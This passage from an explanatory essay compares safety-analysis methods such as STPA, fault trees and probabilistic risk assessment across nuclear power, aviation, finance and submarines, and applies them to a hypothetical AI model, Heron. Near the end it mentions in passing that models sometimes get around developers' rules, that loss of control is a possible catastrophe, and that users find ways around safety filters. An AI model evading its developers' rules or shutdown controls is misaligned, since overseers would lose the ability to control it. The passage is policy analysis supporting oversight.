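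*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) avoided some of these problems by training all 21 of its participants, students at the University of Stuttgart. They used STPA, fault trees, and FMEA, an older method that lists how each part could fail, to look for safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective but took the most time, whereas the STPA team at the fertilizer plant needed less than half as much time as the HAZOP team. Students analyzing software in a classroom may not behave like professionals at a plant, and the researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with experts in industry.

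Regulators have tried the method too. According to a 2021 report summarized in MIT's list of publications on STAMP, NRC staff used it to find real flaws in the digital controls of nuclear plants that teams using traditional methods had missed, and considered it a suitable complement to the agency's existing work. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), written for the FAA, describes a similar trial in which experts from American, European and Brazilian agencies found both benefits and limitations. Thomas co-wrote both reports, so much of the favorable evidence comes from one of the method's main developers.

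None of this evidence concerns catastrophic misuse of AI, and Heron has no blueprint in which an analyst could notice a missing command. STPA would probably be good at finding the partner's site and the outdated tests, because both involve people and procedures. It would help less with an ability that nobody suspects the model has.

### STAMP and accident rates

No study seems to have shown that organizations using STAMP have fewer accidents. Leveson wrote in January 2026 that many industries, particularly aviation, use a systems approach "to significantly decrease accident rates". But the approach she describes is broader than STAMP, and flying became much safer over several decades in which engines, training and navigation also improved. The studies above count the hazards analysts found, and finding more hazards should prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them.

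Measuring the effect directly would be slow. Suppose a type of plant averages one major accident per 1,000 years of operation, and STAMP halves that rate. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence, researchers would need to observe about 25 accidents in plants without STAMP and 12 or 13 in plants with it. That takes about 25,000 years of operation in each group, or 25 years with 1,000 plants in each.

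Neither numeric tolerances nor constraints have been proven to reduce accidents. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modeling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, but these industries also have strict design rules, and the effects are hard to separate.

### Five industries that use both

Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries and concluded that each combines fixed rules, which don't depend on an estimated probability, with probabilistic assessment:

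| Industry | Fixed rule or test | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A reactor must survive a major coolant leak even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time | Analysts estimate how often thousands of accident sequences would occur |
| Aviation | An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Airlines and manufacturers rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
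| Finance | Banks must show that they could withstand a severe recession chosen by the regulator | Banks calculate the loss that they would exceed on, say, only 5 percent of days |
| Cybersecurity | A standard score rates how severe a software flaw is, largely without regard to the chance of an attack | Insurers and companies estimate yearly losses in dollars |
| Submarines | The hull must stay watertight, and the crew must be able to recover from flooding | Analysts estimate the risk of new technology such as lithium-ion batteries |

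The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, comes closest to what Leveson recommends. The Navy won't certify a submarine without verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, even if the work was done well. It doesn't accept probabilistic assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. Separate groups are responsible for design, materials and construction, so each can check the others.

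The pattern is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. A severity score for software flaws isn't a rule that forbids anything. The submarine battery estimates come from a study of conventional submarines, whereas SUBSAFE covers the US nuclear fleet, so they don't come from one program using both methods. The evidence for nuclear power and aviation is much stronger, and the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures is another fixed rule that applies regardless of probability.

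Combining the approaches also means deciding which one prevails when they disagree. The NRC has said since 1995 that probabilistic assessment should complement its fixed rules. But since 2019 it has told its staff to consider risk estimates where strict application of rules such as the single-failure criterion is unnecessary, so an estimate can help relax a rule. STPA can also identify scenarios for a risk estimate to include. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) does this in a case study of a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland.

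Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for advanced AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove they can't happen. They also think today's models cannot meet such a rule, for three reasons. A general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to list every credible accident, as nuclear engineers do. Models sometimes get around developers' rules, so even a well-defined limit may not hold. And nobody can safely test whether a catastrophe such as loss of control would happen. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe, and into methods for understanding how existing models reach their decisions.

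Zero probability is a much stricter demand than any in the table. The rule for airliners requires manufacturers to demonstrate one particular ability under specified conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that no airliner will crash after an engine failure. A regulator could set similar rules for the controls around Heron, even though nobody understands the model itself. The company can show that the tests covered the right version, that every copy stops within ten minutes of an order, and that all requests pass through the filters.

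The company cannot show in the same way that the public will never get help with a biological weapon. The filters are usually trained models too, with no drawings to check, and users keep inventing new ways around them. For that constraint, it can only report how often skilled testers got through, and the regulator has to decide whether that failure rate is low enough.
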